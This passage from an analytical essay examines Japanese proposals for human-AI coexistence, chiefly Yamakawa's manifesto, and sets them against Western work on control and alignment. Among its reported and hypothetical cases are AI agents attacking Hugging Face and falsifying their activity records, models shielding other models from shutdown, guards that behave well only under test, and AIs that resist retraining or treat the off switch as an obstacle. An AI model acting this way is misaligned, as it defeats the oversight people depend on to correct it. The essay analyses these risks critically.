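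He concluded that, at the current level of technology, AIs would probably need more than 100 years to become fully independent without human support, and that people could shorten this considerably by helping.

The remaining run, the second with Gemini, reversed the order. It rated independence as easiest for AIs alone in space, where most technologies scored 2.5, meaning no more than a few decades. Yamakawa treated this as a possible insight and suggested reasons such as plentiful sunlight, a stable environment and freedom from regulation. A mistake seems more likely, because the same model gave the opposite ranking in its other run and misreading the scale would produce this kind of reversal.

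Even the four consistent runs are weak evidence. The models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is partly repetition. The records are also unreliable. The paper dates all the later runs to July 2023, but Google didn't release Gemini until that December. Yamakawa himself warned against trusting the ratings too much, but he added that human forecasts without clear reasoning may be no more credible, which is fair but a reason to distrust both.

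The list of technologies includes the ability to follow human ethics, which the models rated most difficult when no people were present. An AI doesn't need human ethics to run a chip factory, so including this item may make AI independence look further away than it is.

The estimate of a century applies only to AIs that get no help, which is its most important limitation. Companies already pay people to automate factories, mines and warehouses, so the present world is closest to the case of full support, for which the estimate was several decades. Yamakawa also noted that AIs could speed up research on learning and adaptation, because this research depends more on computers than on slow physical experiments.

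Later evidence from robotics somewhat supports the slower estimates. At the SIG-AGI panel in August 2025, Iwahashi said that nobody had yet built general-purpose robots or robots that truly cooperated with people. He thought AI was unlikely to seriously threaten humanity for at least a few decades. Endo added that even recent AI agents were unstable in simple operations.

Endo's remark already looks more dated than Iwahashi's. Less than a year later, hundreds of agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, but none of them could have replaced a burnt-out power supply. Some factories already run for long periods without workers on the floor, but people still repair the machines and build new factories. AIs could therefore overtake people in most intellectual work years before they could keep running without human help. At the panel, Yamakawa said the remaining technical barriers provide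 valuable time to prepare.

### The price of helping

While AIs can't sustain themselves, people can trade their work for good treatment. Yamakawa pointed out that people might delay AI self-sufficiency to keep this advantage, but that AIs that wanted to survive might resist, and the two sides could become lasting opponents. If people instead help AIs become self-sufficient, relations may improve, but AIs will need people less, and people couldn't force them to stay friendly.

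People may never decide together whether to automate repairs. A company that automates its repairs saves money immediately, while everyone shares the loss of leverage over superintelligence. Each company therefore has a reason to automate, even if they would all be safer not doing so.

AIs could also trade for the help they need. Yamakawa thought people might willingly work for AIs if the knowledge they got in return improved their lives, although he worried that AIs might force them to work instead. People have leverage only if enough of them can refuse at the same time. If a chip factory needs 5,000 technicians and 50,000 people have the skills, a strike fails when a tenth of them are willing to work.

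A strike would also take time to have an effect. Suppose an AI's computers last five years and it has enough spares for another five. If it can learn to make its own computers within eight years, it can outlast the strike.

AIs' good behaviour while they still depend on people is very weak evidence of how they will treat people afterwards. If AIs will become self-sufficient in 2040, an AI that plans to abandon people at that point has the same reason to treat them well in 2035 as one that plans to keep them for ever.

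As a partial solution, people could automate most work but stay in charge of a few steps that AIs need and will find hard to learn. Yamakawa's ratings, which may not be reliable, suggest self-replication, which requires chip factories, and acquiring raw materials. This would cost much less than refusing all automation. People could also hand over the remaining steps gradually, in return for safeguards they could check. But every country able to build chip factories would have to cooperate, and once people had handed over the last step, they would have nothing left to trade.

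### Would rights for AIs make people safer?

Yoshinori Okamoto, Yamakawa's co-author on the later version of the programme, thinks people should also offer AIs rights. That version includes the well-being of AI among its aims. In *Alignment and Human Rights (AI Rights) of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Okamoto described an AGI as a model of the world, a problem-solving engine and a function that evaluates results. Okamoto proposed that it should have the right to stop solving problems, to stop evaluating, and to remain in a state where it does not distinguish itself from other things.

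Most of these are rights to rest. If constant work or evaluation distressed an AI, such rights would remove one reason for it to resist its operators. But an AI that badly wanted to finish a task, such as mapping the ocean floor, would want a right to keep running rather than a right to stop. Yamakawa told the August panel that a language model had proposed almost the same thing to him, a guarantee of constant activity, but that limited computing power made it unrealistic.

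Okamoto (2024) also argued that AI rights are necessary, stating this as a theorem in *Human Rights (AI Rights) and Consciousness of AGI* and proving it "under certain assumptions". In *Legal Personality and AI Rights of AGI*, Okamoto (2025) gave the more practical reason that such rights, though mainly for the benefit of AIs, could also contribute to symbiosis with superintelligence.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) develop a similar idea to protect people. They expect AGIs to have goals that people don't want, which would put the two sides in strategic competition and could lead to catastrophic violence. They think existing law would make this worse, so they propose giving AGIs the private-law rights that let people and companies own things and enforce contracts.

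A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how this could work. Suppose an AI would gain 100 units by defeating people and has a 30% chance of success, so fighting is worth 30 units on average. If it has no rights and expects people to take everything it makes, peace is worth nothing to it and it should fight. If it can earn and keep 40 units through trade, it should choose peace. But if its chance of victory rises to 50%, fighting is worth 50 units, which is more than it would earn through trade. Rights can therefore prevent a war between parties of similar strength, but they protect people much less from an AI that is sure to win.

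Letting AIs own property could also speed up a peaceful defeat of humanity. They could buy land and energy, and Kulveit and colleagues have described how AIs might legally outbid people for what humans need to live. People could limit how much an AI may own, but each limit would also give it less reason to keep the peace.

Ohya, in *AGI と社会と人類と* ("AGI, society and humanity"), distinguishes two reasons for treating an AGI as a legal person: what it is (intrinsic personhood) and the good consequences of recognising it as one (instrumental personhood). If people grant rights only to keep the peace, they have a reason to withdraw them when the danger passes, and an AI that knows this has less reason to trust them. Okamoto's appeal to the benefit to AIs themselves could make a promise of rights more credible, but only if people really believe that AIs can benefit.

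Ohya, of Keio University, also asks whether a networked AGI contains separate individuals. Unless this question is answered, an AI could multiply its claims by copying itself, just as it could multiply its votes. At the August panel, Yamakawa suggested that people might have to treat a hundred copies as one unit.

### The manifesto and its plans

In June 2025 Yamakawa turned his research programme into a public campaign with *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*. People who sign it say they believe humanity has its best chance of a lasting future if people, AIs and other intelligences live and thrive together, look after one another's well-being and prevent catastrophes. They can sign by name or anonymously, and signing doesn't commit them to any particular action.

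The nine early signatories included Shunichi Amari, a mathematician known for his work on neural networks; Hitoshi Matsubara, who works on game-playing AI; the roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi; and the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi. Yampolskiy's signature is consistent with his pessimism about control, since someone can think coexistence is the most promising option and still expect it to fail.

Yamakawa listed several activities that might follow, including suppressing, in the short term, human conflicts that harm the most advanced AIs. Preventing a war that would destroy data centres would also protect people, but the AIs' interests and people's won't always coincide.

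In July he presented four pillars, according to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*. One was Emergent Machine Ethics, his research on how AIs and people might form ethical norms together. The others were an AI immune system, a mutual benefit treaty and resilient human organisations.

### The AI immune system

The immune system would be a decentralised global network that detects harmful AI activity and quickly isolates or shuts down the AIs responsible. Yamakawa and two other speakers discussed it on 22 July 2025, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* (2025). They were particularly worried about an "agent chain reaction", in which AI agents influence one another and cause an unforeseen cascade. Kazuya Saginawa, chief executive of the data science company bitgrit, compared it to a pandemic. Such a chain reaction could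 begin without malice, for example when one agent passes on false information and others act on it.

Such a cascade could be extremely fast. If each affected agent affects one more every ten seconds, a single agent becomes 64 after one minute and more than a billion after five. The speakers therefore wanted simple reflexes as well as ethical judgment. For example, the system might shut down an agent within ten seconds if the agent used an abnormal amount of computing resources.

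Saginawa's company already combines audits by a community of people with verifiable credentials, which are digital certificates showing who made an AI and that nobody has tampered with it. The certificates don't show what the AI will do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a well-known developer, and valid certificates would have identified them correctly without stopping them.

Hayashi proposed "cognitive warfare" for cases in which people can't easily shut AIs down. People could try to change the beliefs of a whole group of agents with information, much as politicians do in an election campaign. He also described simulations in which language models with opposing opinions moved towards neutral positions when they talked to each other, which is some evidence that AIs can influence one another's views. But an attacker could use the same methods on the immune system. AIs that discovered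 such a campaign might also stop trusting people, which is the danger Yamakawa saw in bluffing about kill switches.

### Who would check the immune system?

A biological immune system sometimes attacks healthy tissue, and an artificial one could do the same on a large scale. Suppose it monitors a million agents, 100 of them dangerous, and stops 99% of the dangerous agents but also 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop 99 dangerous agents and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the agents it stopped would be harmless. If some of those agents run hospitals or power stations, the shutdowns could themselves start a cascade.

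People can't review each case beforehand if the system has to act within ten seconds. They could let it suspend agents briefly and require a separate review before it deletes them or keeps them switched off. That would limit the harm from a false alarm, though even a short suspension could be serious in an operating theatre.

Saginawa asked how a society of AIs with different beliefs would decide what counts as deviant behaviour. Yamakawa answered that people should separate facts from values. He expected evidence to settle disputes about facts, while disputes about values would need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. This is sensible, but the system still has to decide whether to stop a particular agent. If an agent leaks a government's secrets to prevent a war, some people will call it a criminal and others a hero, and the system can't satisfy both.

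People also have to monitor the guards. Researchers have seen models protect other models from shutdown, and some of the agents in the July 2026 attack falsified their own activity records. Guards built on the same model as the agents they watch might share those agents' faults or help them. People could use guards of several independent designs and test them with harmless agents that imitate dangerous ones, as airports test their staff with fake weapons. However, a very capable guard might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasted.

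At the August panel, Yamakawa suggested that the number of AIs with final decision-making authority would probably have to be limited to between 10 and 100. He thought that larger numbers would make runaway behaviour and conspiracies more likely. People could examine ten AIs more thoroughly than a million, but a group of ten can usually also keep a secret better, and such a small group fits poorly with his principle of building a decentralised society.

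The speakers in July also asked how anyone could monitor opaque AIs developed abroad, and they stressed the importance of domestic data centres. A government can inspect machines on its own territory, but a global monitoring system would need access to every country's machines, including military ones. Another suggestion was that AI could write the safety rules and keep updating them. The rules would then keep up with new dangers, but AIs would be writing and enforcing the rules meant to constrain them.

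### A treaty and a handover

The mutual benefit treaty would be an international framework for people and AIs to operate joint defence systems worldwide. It is still only an outline. A company may replace an AI model within months, and it is unclear whether the new model would be bound by the old one's promises. Treaties between states mostly avoid this problem because a state can last for centuries.

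People would be wise to negotiate while AIs still need them. But AIs that accepted terms because they were weak might stop honouring them once they were no longer weak. A treaty would be safer if other AIs also lost something when one of them broke it, because they would then have their own reasons to help people enforce it.

The resilient human organisations would be decentralised groups that AIs trust and that help lead the gradual handover to AI-led governance. But a group that owes its position to the AIs' trust may not represent anyone else, just as local leaders trusted by an occupying army may not represent the population. To speak for humanity, these groups would need a mandate from other people and the freedom to include members whom the AIs disliked.

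Each step towards AI-led governance should also depend on a test that the AIs could fail. For example, they might run a region's electricity supply for ten years with a human veto before people let them run its courts. Inoue cites recent studies in which language models struggled to represent diverse values and help people reach a consensus, so current models might well fail a test of democratic government. Later ones may do better. But even perfect results under a veto wouldn't show how the AIs would behave without it, and the last stage of the plan would probably remove it.

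### Why some people hesitated to sign

On 15 July 2025, about a month after publishing the manifesto, Yamakawa held the first of four discussion evenings for people who were interested but had doubts. Some of the participants have since become more involved. The council of the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026) includes the chief executive of bitgrit and a writer known as bioshok, who posts information about AI risks on social media.

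At the first evening, Yamakawa, Matsubara and bioshok discussed why support was growing slowly. Some people feared that AI would improve so fast that it would dominate everyone before symbiosis could begin. The speakers thought others instinctively feared a more intelligent being or came from cultures that place humans above everything else. Employees of AI companies might agree privately but find it hard to say so, because their employers officially describe AI as a tool.

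The fear about speed is the most serious of these, because it is also an argument against the plan. Treaties and trusted organisations take years to build, so they would be of little use if an AI overtook humanity within days, which Yamakawa himself once thought possible. The panel's best answer was to strengthen cybersecurity and keep power from concentrating in a few hands, so that an AI would have less to gain from an attack. People who reject the manifesto could support those measures too.

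A reader objected online that equal coexistence would first require people to solve alignment or control. A defender of the manifesto replied that the manifesto implied spending more on both, and that coexistence wouldn't necessarily be equal. The sentence that people sign doesn't mention equality, but the announcement advocated "equal coexistence with AI", so the reader's confusion is understandable.

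Matsubara tried to reassure people who see AI only as a tool by arguing that a tool can also be a partner. His example was shogi. When programs began to challenge human players, some researchers received threats, but professionals now train with the programs. Sota Fujii, who held all eight major titles at 21, practises on a powerful computer he built, and his success has brought the game more attention than ever. This is good evidence that people can remain valuable to one another after machines surpass them, but weaker evidence about whether they would be valuable to the machines, since a shogi program has no control over whether human players continue to exist.

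## Does coexistence differ from control and alignment?

Yamakawa offers coexistence as an alternative to what most Western researchers do about dangerous AI. When he announced *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, he wrote that "guardrails" and "alignment" dominate Western discussion of AI safety, and he described both as unilateral control. Yamakawa later introduced his discussion evenings with a call to accept AI as a partner and give up the "master-servant framework". In their machine ethics paper of December 2025, Yamakawa and colleagues turned the contrast into two paradigms:

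| | Control Paradigm | Symbiosis Paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | People supervise AIs from outside and above | AIs develop ethics through interaction, with some human guidance |
| Source of ethics | Human values defined in advance | Norms that people and AIs form together |
| Direction of influence | From people to AIs | Both ways |
| Main difficulty | Keeping control | Whether a superintelligence adopts ethics that favour coexistence |

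Their examples of the Control Paradigm were formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and training with human feedback. The two paradigms are less separate in practice. After the Singapore workshop of January 2026, the organisers wrote in *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* that the new field complements formal methods rather than rejecting them.

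The Japanese plans also involve a lot of control, though AIs would do much of the controlling. The AI immune system would shut down harmful AIs, and the arbiters in Yamakawa's 2019 society would issue compulsory rulings. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, pointed out that an AI that switches on a more powerful AI may face its own control problem. Unless its members stayed roughly equal in power, a society of AIs would face the same difficulty that made Yamakawa doubt human control.

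### Control and alignment are different problems

The Japanese proposals contrast coexistence with control and alignment, which they treat as a single approach. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether AIs could become legal persons, treats control and alignment as two separate kinds of risk.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly distinguished capability control, which limits what an AI can do (for example by isolating it or adding an off switch), from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. According to Yampolskiy, it is generally agreed that capability control is a temporary measure at best. Many Western researchers therefore work on alignment for much the same reason that Yamakawa works on coexistence, because they don't expect to contain a superintelligence forever.

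Differences in terminology obscure some of this agreement. In *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, Torres (2019) called for more work on the "control problem", but defined it as ensuring that a superhuman AI improves human well-being, which is closer to alignment as defined here. The hope for a kind AI instead of a restrained one is also much older than the manifesto. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky set out to describe the design that a benevolent AI would need.

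Yamakawa objects mainly to permanent human control. Like alignment researchers, he wants AIs whose goals are good for people, but he expects the AIs to form those goals partly by themselves.

### What happens after control fails

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts expert opinion into three groups. Supporters of the dominance doctrine think the first state or company to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power, and assume the builder will be able to control it. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control and then die out or permanently lose power. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing order.

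Yamakawa shares the expectation that control will probably fail, but he thinks people might still live well afterwards. The classification has no category for this view, which suggests it is unusual among the experts surveyed.

The forecasts differ less than the two paradigms suggest. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, but admitted that success wasn't guaranteed. Yampolskiy, who works in Kentucky, is more pessimistic than Yamakawa, who allowed that someone might still find a revolutionary method of control.

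Yampolskiy and Yamakawa respond differently to their pessimism about control. Yampolskiy defined the central problem as how people can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. Yamakawa asks what people should do if they can't. They don't disagree about whether control matters, but the difference is substantive because preparation for losing control doesn't get done if everyone works on keeping it.

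### Whose values count?

The claim that the Control Paradigm relies on values defined in advance is unfair to several of its best-known thinkers. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". If people had built such an AI in 1800, it would not have to defend slavery forever, because it would try to work out what its makers would have wanted if they had understood more. It might well conclude that they would have opposed slavery.

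Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also rejected fixed goals in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wanted machines to start out uncertain about what people prefer and to learn this from how people behave. Such a machine could keep learning if people's preferences changed.

Yudkowsky and Russell did, however, take people as the source of the values. A formal definition by the researcher Gordon Worley, which Yampolskiy also quotes, shows what this can mean. Let U_H(x) be how much people value an outcome x, and U_A(x) how much an AI values it. The AI is aligned with people over a set of outcomes if, for every x and y in the set,

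if U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y), then U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

In other words, whenever people like y at least as much as x, so does the AI. If people are indifferent between x and y, the condition applies in both directions, so the AI must be indifferent too. For example, if people don't care whether an AI spends its spare time composing string quartets or mapping the ocean floor, an aligned AI can't care either. Worley seems not to have intended this, because he expected AIs to have preferences about things that don't matter to people. Replacing the first ≤ with < would solve the problem, since the condition would then apply only when people have a preference.

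Even under the corrected definition, an AI's preferences don't count once people have the slightest preference. Suppose an AI could suffer, as Yamakawa thinks possible, and leaving it in pain would save people a little money. The definition requires the AI to accept this. The manifesto asks people and AIs to protect each other's well-being, so under it the AI's strong interest in avoiding pain should presumably outweigh the small saving.

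This is a real moral disagreement, though it matters only if AIs have interests that count morally. Some English-language writers agree with Yamakawa on this point, and a supporter of alignment could too, if they decided that human values, properly understood, include concern for AIs.

### One AI or many?

Yampolskiy thinks several AIs are harder to make safe than one. But according to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Yamakawa and the other speakers at the first discussion evening thought people would have a more stable relationship with many AIs that hold different values than with a single dominant superintelligence.

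Either view can be right, depending on how much damage one bad AI can do. As an illustration, suppose that each new superintelligence has a 90% chance of being safe, independently of the others. With only one, people have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. With ten, the chance that all of them are safe is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or 35%. This is the relevant figure if a single unsafe AI can destroy everyone, and it supports Yampolskiy. But if any six safe AIs can contain the other four, people need only six of the ten to be safe, and the chance of that is about 99.8%.

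The advantage disappears if the AIs are all alike. Ten copies of one model are either all safe or all unsafe, so the chance is 90% again, whether or not a majority could contain a minority. The disagreement is therefore mostly about two facts, whether defence is easier than attack and how independent the AIs would be. It also doesn't divide Japan from the West, since Bostrom analysed multipolar worlds as well as singletons, and Yamakawa has said that even a singleton would be relatively good for people if it valued diversity.

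### Who has the last word?

Russell's proposal keeps people in charge by giving the machine a reason to defer to them. Suppose a machine thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to people and a 30% chance of costing them 20. If it acts without asking, the plan is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

point on average. If it lets people switch it off whenever the plan would hurt them, the average rises to

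0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The machine does better by its own standards if it leaves the switch alone, because people have information about their preferences that it lacks. The figures are illustrative and depend on people recognising a bad plan. The argument also weakens as the machine learns more about those preferences. If it becomes certain that the plan is worth 10 points, it gains nothing by asking.

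Yamakawa and his co-authors want AIs to develop their own ethical views, which would further weaken this reason to defer. An AI that is confident in its own ethics, or gives weight to its own interests, may regard the off switch as an obstacle. They would accept this in a mature society, where AIs and people influence each other and neither simply commands the other.

The handover to AI-led governance and the "life revolution" of Yamakawa and Matsuo would both leave people with less than an equal share of power. Yamakawa also suggested that friendly AIs could take charge of catastrophic technologies such as nuclear weapons. This suggestion is his largest practical difference from most control researchers, because whoever controls the most dangerous weapons can probably decide everything else too.

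The difference also affects what counts as success. Superintelligences might govern a world in which people are healthy and free in their daily lives but cannot overrule any important decision. This could satisfy the manifesto, whose goal is a shared life in which everyone flourishes, but it would fail under Yampolskiy's definition, which requires people to remain in control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* counts permanent loss of power, like extinction, as a catastrophe.

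People who reject Yamakawa's standard have a good reason, since a population that can't overrule its rulers has no remedy if they become cruel. But it would be odd to call that outcome as great a failure as extinction. Yamakawa's lower standard is useful for ranking the outcomes that remain after control has failed, but much less suitable as a target while people can still choose something better.

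### Does coexistence need alignment anyway?

The LessWrong reader who objected to *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* thought that a superintelligence would eventually do something catastrophic unless people first solved alignment or control. Whether this is true depends on how much "alignment" requires. Consider three possible futures:

- Shared: people do well, and AIs have room for projects of their own.
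- Servant: people do slightly better still, and AIs have nothing.
- Empty: AIs have everything, and people are dead.

Suppose people prefer the servant future, then the shared one, then the empty one. An AI that likes the shared future best isn't aligned with them by Worley's definition, because people slightly prefer the servant future. But people still do well if the AI gets its way. So for coexistence, it's enough that the AI's favourite among the futures it can bring about is one in which people flourish, even if the AI doesn't want everything that people want.

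People may survive even if the AI would most like a future without them, provided that they or other AIs can block that future or make the AI lose more than it gains by pursuing it. Salib and Goldstein hope that rights for AIs would work this way. Their proposal doesn't require alignment, but people or their allies must keep some power.

If nobody can stop or punish the AI, coexistence requires the AI's own goals to favour human survival, whether designers gave it those goals or it developed them through contact with other AIs. Yamakawa and his co-authors come close to conceding this, since they name a superintelligence's ethics as the greatest challenge for their own paradigm. Their proposal differs from alignment in how the AI would come to have such goals.

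A defender of the manifesto answered the objection with a narrower case for coexistence research. The defender thought there was a non-negligible chance that a superintelligence would be neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned, in which case the research could look for ways to avoid s-risks, futures with suffering on an enormous scale.

Yamakawa's idea of an intermediary between people and superintelligence might help even if control fails and alignment partly fails. Suppose a superintelligence sincerely wants people to have good lives but thinks a good life is a long and safe one, so it confines everyone to comfortable rooms. Control has failed because nobody can force it to stop, and alignment has partly failed because its values are slightly wrong. But it would want to know about its mistake, and an intermediary that understood both sides could explain it. Planning for communication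 could make a large difference in this case, but it would make none if the AI didn't care about people at all.

Partial alignment can also be worse than indifference. A superintelligence that wanted people to exist, but didn't care how they felt, might keep billions of them alive in misery. An indifferent one probably wouldn't. So researchers who plan for partial failure can't assume that every small increase in an AI's concern for people makes people safer.

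The reply leaves open how the two kinds of work would affect each other. Researchers could pursue both, but it is harder to write laws and treaties that serve both. If a government required an AI's consent before anyone altered its goals, AIs might trust people more, but engineers who found a dangerous fault might be unable to repair it. A handover to AI-led governance would have the same effect on a larger scale.

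### The same tools with a different purpose

Coexistence overlaps with alignment most clearly in Human Co-creation Groundwork, the part of Emergent Machine Ethics in which people give AIs their starting values. Its methods, which alignment researchers already use, include imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning and extensions of Constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and a model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers.

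Yamakawa and colleagues maintain that their approach differs fundamentally in other respects:

- People use the methods to set the starting conditions for an AI's ethical development, and don't try to control what follows.
- They explain the reasons for their values instead of imposing them.
- They let the AI's autonomy grow and treat its errors as occasions for dialogue.
- The values also serve as criteria when AIs evaluate one another.

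The distinction between coexistence and the older methods rests partly on a doubtful description of those methods. The authors associate them with permanent external control, but developers who train a model with human feedback change the model itself, and they hope it will behave well when nobody is watching. Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning also want a machine to act well without detailed orders. These methods may fail, but they are meant to shape what happens inside the system.

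Explaining values isn't unique to the Japanese approach either, since a written principle can include its reasons. Other developers sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they usually extend an agent's permissions as they come to trust it, so they don't simply minimise autonomy.

The difference in purpose would show up when an AI disagreed with the people who trained it. Suppose two laboratories use identical data and methods, but one wants control and the other wants co-creation. An observer might be unable to tell them apart until, after some years, both of their AIs conclude that a million copies of an AI deserve more electricity than a city of a million people. The laboratory that wants control retrains its AI to correct it. The one that wants co-creation discusses the matter, and in the mature phase of the plan it might have to accept that the AI could be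 right.

So the claimed difference is real, but it comes from who may correct whom and for how long, rather than from the training methods. A developer could postpone the choice by using the groundwork now and keeping the power to correct the AI until there was good evidence about its character. Dialogue alone would also be a poor response to some errors. If an AI wrongly decided to release a dangerous virus, people would need to stop it before discussing its reasons.

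### English-language proposals for coexistence

Western work on AI safety is too varied to fit in one paradigm. At the first discussion evening, the speakers themselves mentioned Bostrom as a Western philosopher who now emphasises trustworthy relationships between people and AI systems.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has largely abandoned the idea of human control over AI. eWeek's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* reports that he told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AI systems would find ways around human attempts to subdue them. He suggested giving them "maternal instincts" instead. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, presents this as Hinton's answer to AI's goal of gaining more control. Fortune also reported his view that the idea of people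 controlling AI will no longer be relevant once it reaches superintelligence.

Hinton gives up control but still relies on alignment, because engineers would have to build the maternal instinct. He described the goal more than a method for reaching it. His model is also less equal than Yamakawa's, because a good mother protects her baby but doesn't govern with it as a partner. She also expects the baby to grow up, whereas people might stay dependent on a superintelligence forever.

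*Eigenism* (2026) argues, much as the manifesto does, that an AI that people merely restrain has no deep reason to be loyal to them, so the relationship weakens when the restraint does. It proposes starting with a personal bond between one human and one AI. Many such bonds would then support a shared political order, which an institution would preserve across generations. But an AI devoted to one person might help that person harm everyone else. This would increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, the danger that Yamakawa compared to a room full of bombs.

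Yamakawa and his co-authors took part of their theory from two other English-language works. *Organic Alignment* (2025), by Emmett Shear and colleagues at the company Softmax, uses the cooperation of cells in a body as a model for AI safety. An important weakness of this comparison is that people and AIs have no common inheritance like that of cells. Most cells in a body carry nearly the same genes and can reproduce in the long run only through the body, which strongly favors cooperation. Even so, cancer cells sometimes multiply at the expense of the rest.

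At the Singapore workshop, Mizuki Oka of the Artificial Life Institute presented another version of organic alignment, which Yamakawa and colleagues summarise in their preface. In Oka's version, people and AIs create shared meanings as they try to predict the world together. This might help them understand each other, but they could still want the same land even if they understood each other perfectly.

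In the other work, *After Alignment* (2023), the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton criticised the assumption that people should be the measure of all intelligence and described a "planetary sapience", an intelligent system on the scale of the whole planet. Yamakawa and his co-authors approved of his emphasis on the evolution of intelligence over forced alignment. But they objected that organic alignment hardly addresses nuclear war or bioterrorism, and that Bratton discusses human-made dangers mainly in connection with climate change. They want a friendly superintelligence to manage catastrophic technologies because they consider human conflict a structural problem.

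Some English-language researchers, including Salib and Goldstein, put more weight on incentives than on an AI's character. Researchers in cooperative AI study how AIs can reach and keep mutually beneficial agreements with one another and with people. In this field, Tewolde and colleagues have run experiments with mediators and contracts, which test something much like the arbitration that Yamakawa proposed in 2019. The Japanese work in this area differs from the English-language work mostly in ambition, since Yamakawa wants such arrangements to survive the arrival of superintelligence.

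### Torres's friendly supersingleton

The closest English-language parallel to Yamakawa's 2019 paper is Torres's argument about government. Torres argued that new technologies are giving small groups the power to do immense harm. Some scholars want states to respond with mass surveillance, but Torres thought the same technologies weaken states' ability to enforce the law. The only plausible escape Torres saw was a "supersingleton", a world government run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract.

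Yamakawa cited Torres's idea and called his own assumptions consistent with it, but he saw engineering as the main difference. His system would consist of many distributed agents and could start with conventional AI and human operators, while he thought Torres's depended on future technology. Spreading the work over many agents makes the system less likely to break down, but agents that all enforce the same goals can still leave people as powerless as a single machine could.

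Torres and Yamakawa drew different lessons from nearly the same danger. Torres concluded that people should give priority to making a superintelligence friendly. Yamakawa worked on how AI agents could settle their disputes, and assumed that their designers had already programmed them to act in good faith. If people are going to let AIs govern, Torres's priority seems safer, because unfriendly AIs working in harmony would be much worse than quarrels among friendly ones, though those would still be a serious problem.

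### A Chinese proposal

Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his colleagues also want a lasting symbiosis with superintelligence, but they call their approach alignment. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) sets out principles for people, for AIs and for both. The shared principles include mutual trust and respect for different kinds of intelligence and for one another's values, rights and autonomy.

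In ordinary alignment, the AI adapts to people, while co-alignment also requires people to change their values to suit a symbiotic society. Yamakawa similarly listed helping society adapt to new ethics among the activities that might follow the manifesto. Both proposals leave open the difficult question of who decides which human values should change. An AI that found people inconvenient could describe its own preferences as the values of a symbiotic society.

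Zeng and his colleagues think that a future superintelligence's view of humanity will depend on the data people provide, how they interact with AI and how they live with the rest of nature. Yamakawa and his co-authors made a similar suggestion about how people treat today's AIs. If a superintelligence did model its conduct on how people treat weaker species, people would have urgent reasons to treat those species better. But it might not learn from their example, or might reject it as immoral, so this is an unproven hope in both countries.

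In the Chinese proposal, Zeng and his colleagues warn that nothing guarantees harmony, and they ask people to do their best to secure it through careful design. They combine human design with mutual adaptation, which weakens the claim that researchers must choose between two paradigms.

### Reception outside Japan

The Japanese work has attracted some attention abroad, mostly from a few people. After the interview by the Future of Life Institute, much of it came through Yampolskiy, whose support is valuable but is still that of one person. He took part in the Philadelphia workshop, signed the manifesto, edited *Artificial Superintelligence* with Allison Duettmann, and edited the volume that contains Torres's chapter.

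Writers on international relations have cited the peacekeeping paper for the claim that developing AGI is more dangerous without world peace. That claim is the background to Yamakawa's argument, and citing it isn't the same as accepting or testing his system of arbiters.

Academic cooperation was closest at the Singapore workshop. According to the preface by Yamakawa and colleagues, a grant from Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering made the workshop possible. The organisers from Manchester and Bergen had worked on machine ethics outside the Japanese group, so the two sides could learn from each other without first agreeing about superintelligence.

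Claims that other scholars have recognised the ecosystem scenario call for some caution. Inoue defends its place beside Bostrom's scenarios partly by citing its recognition in systematic reviews, but both reviews are by Takahashi, who developed the scenario. Inoue's better argument is that Bostrom, Russell and Max Tegmark also set out their views of the future in books without formal peer review. However, many critics have since examined those books in print, which is not true of the ecosystem scenario.

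In an opinion column that NDTV published, the writer responded to the manifesto's central sentence with "Well, kumbaya" and predicted that companies and countries would probably ignore Yamakawa's warning because they fear falling behind. The columnist still saw some merit in thinking of machines as colleagues, and used the manifesto to argue for more safety research outside the companies that sell AI.

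The proposals have drawn little sustained debate online. A short exchange about whether coexistence requires alignment helped clarify the manifesto, because a supporter had to say which kinds of failure the plan was meant to survive.

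## How Japanese are these proposals?

When Yamakawa announced *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* in June 2025, he presented it as a distinctive Japanese contribution to a debate that Western ideas dominate. Calling the proposals Japanese could mean that their authors work in Japan, that the ideas arose there independently of foreign work, or that Japanese culture explains why the authors hold them. Nearly all the authors work in Japan, but that doesn't show where they got their ideas, and an idea that began in Japan may owe nothing to Japanese culture.

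### Where the ideas came from

The best evidence for an independent origin is Yamakawa's own account in his interview with the Future of Life Institute. While at Fujitsu in the late 1990s, he realised the importance of what he called creative intelligence, roughly what researchers now call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself again. The term "singularity" was not yet widespread, and he learned only in the late 2000s that others had thought of this long before. The British mathematician I. J. Good had described such a process in 1965.

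Yamakawa had a similar experience when he began research on reinforcement learning around 1990. Chris Watkins had just introduced Q-learning, now a standard method in that field, but news travelled slowly and Yamakawa didn't hear about it for about two years.

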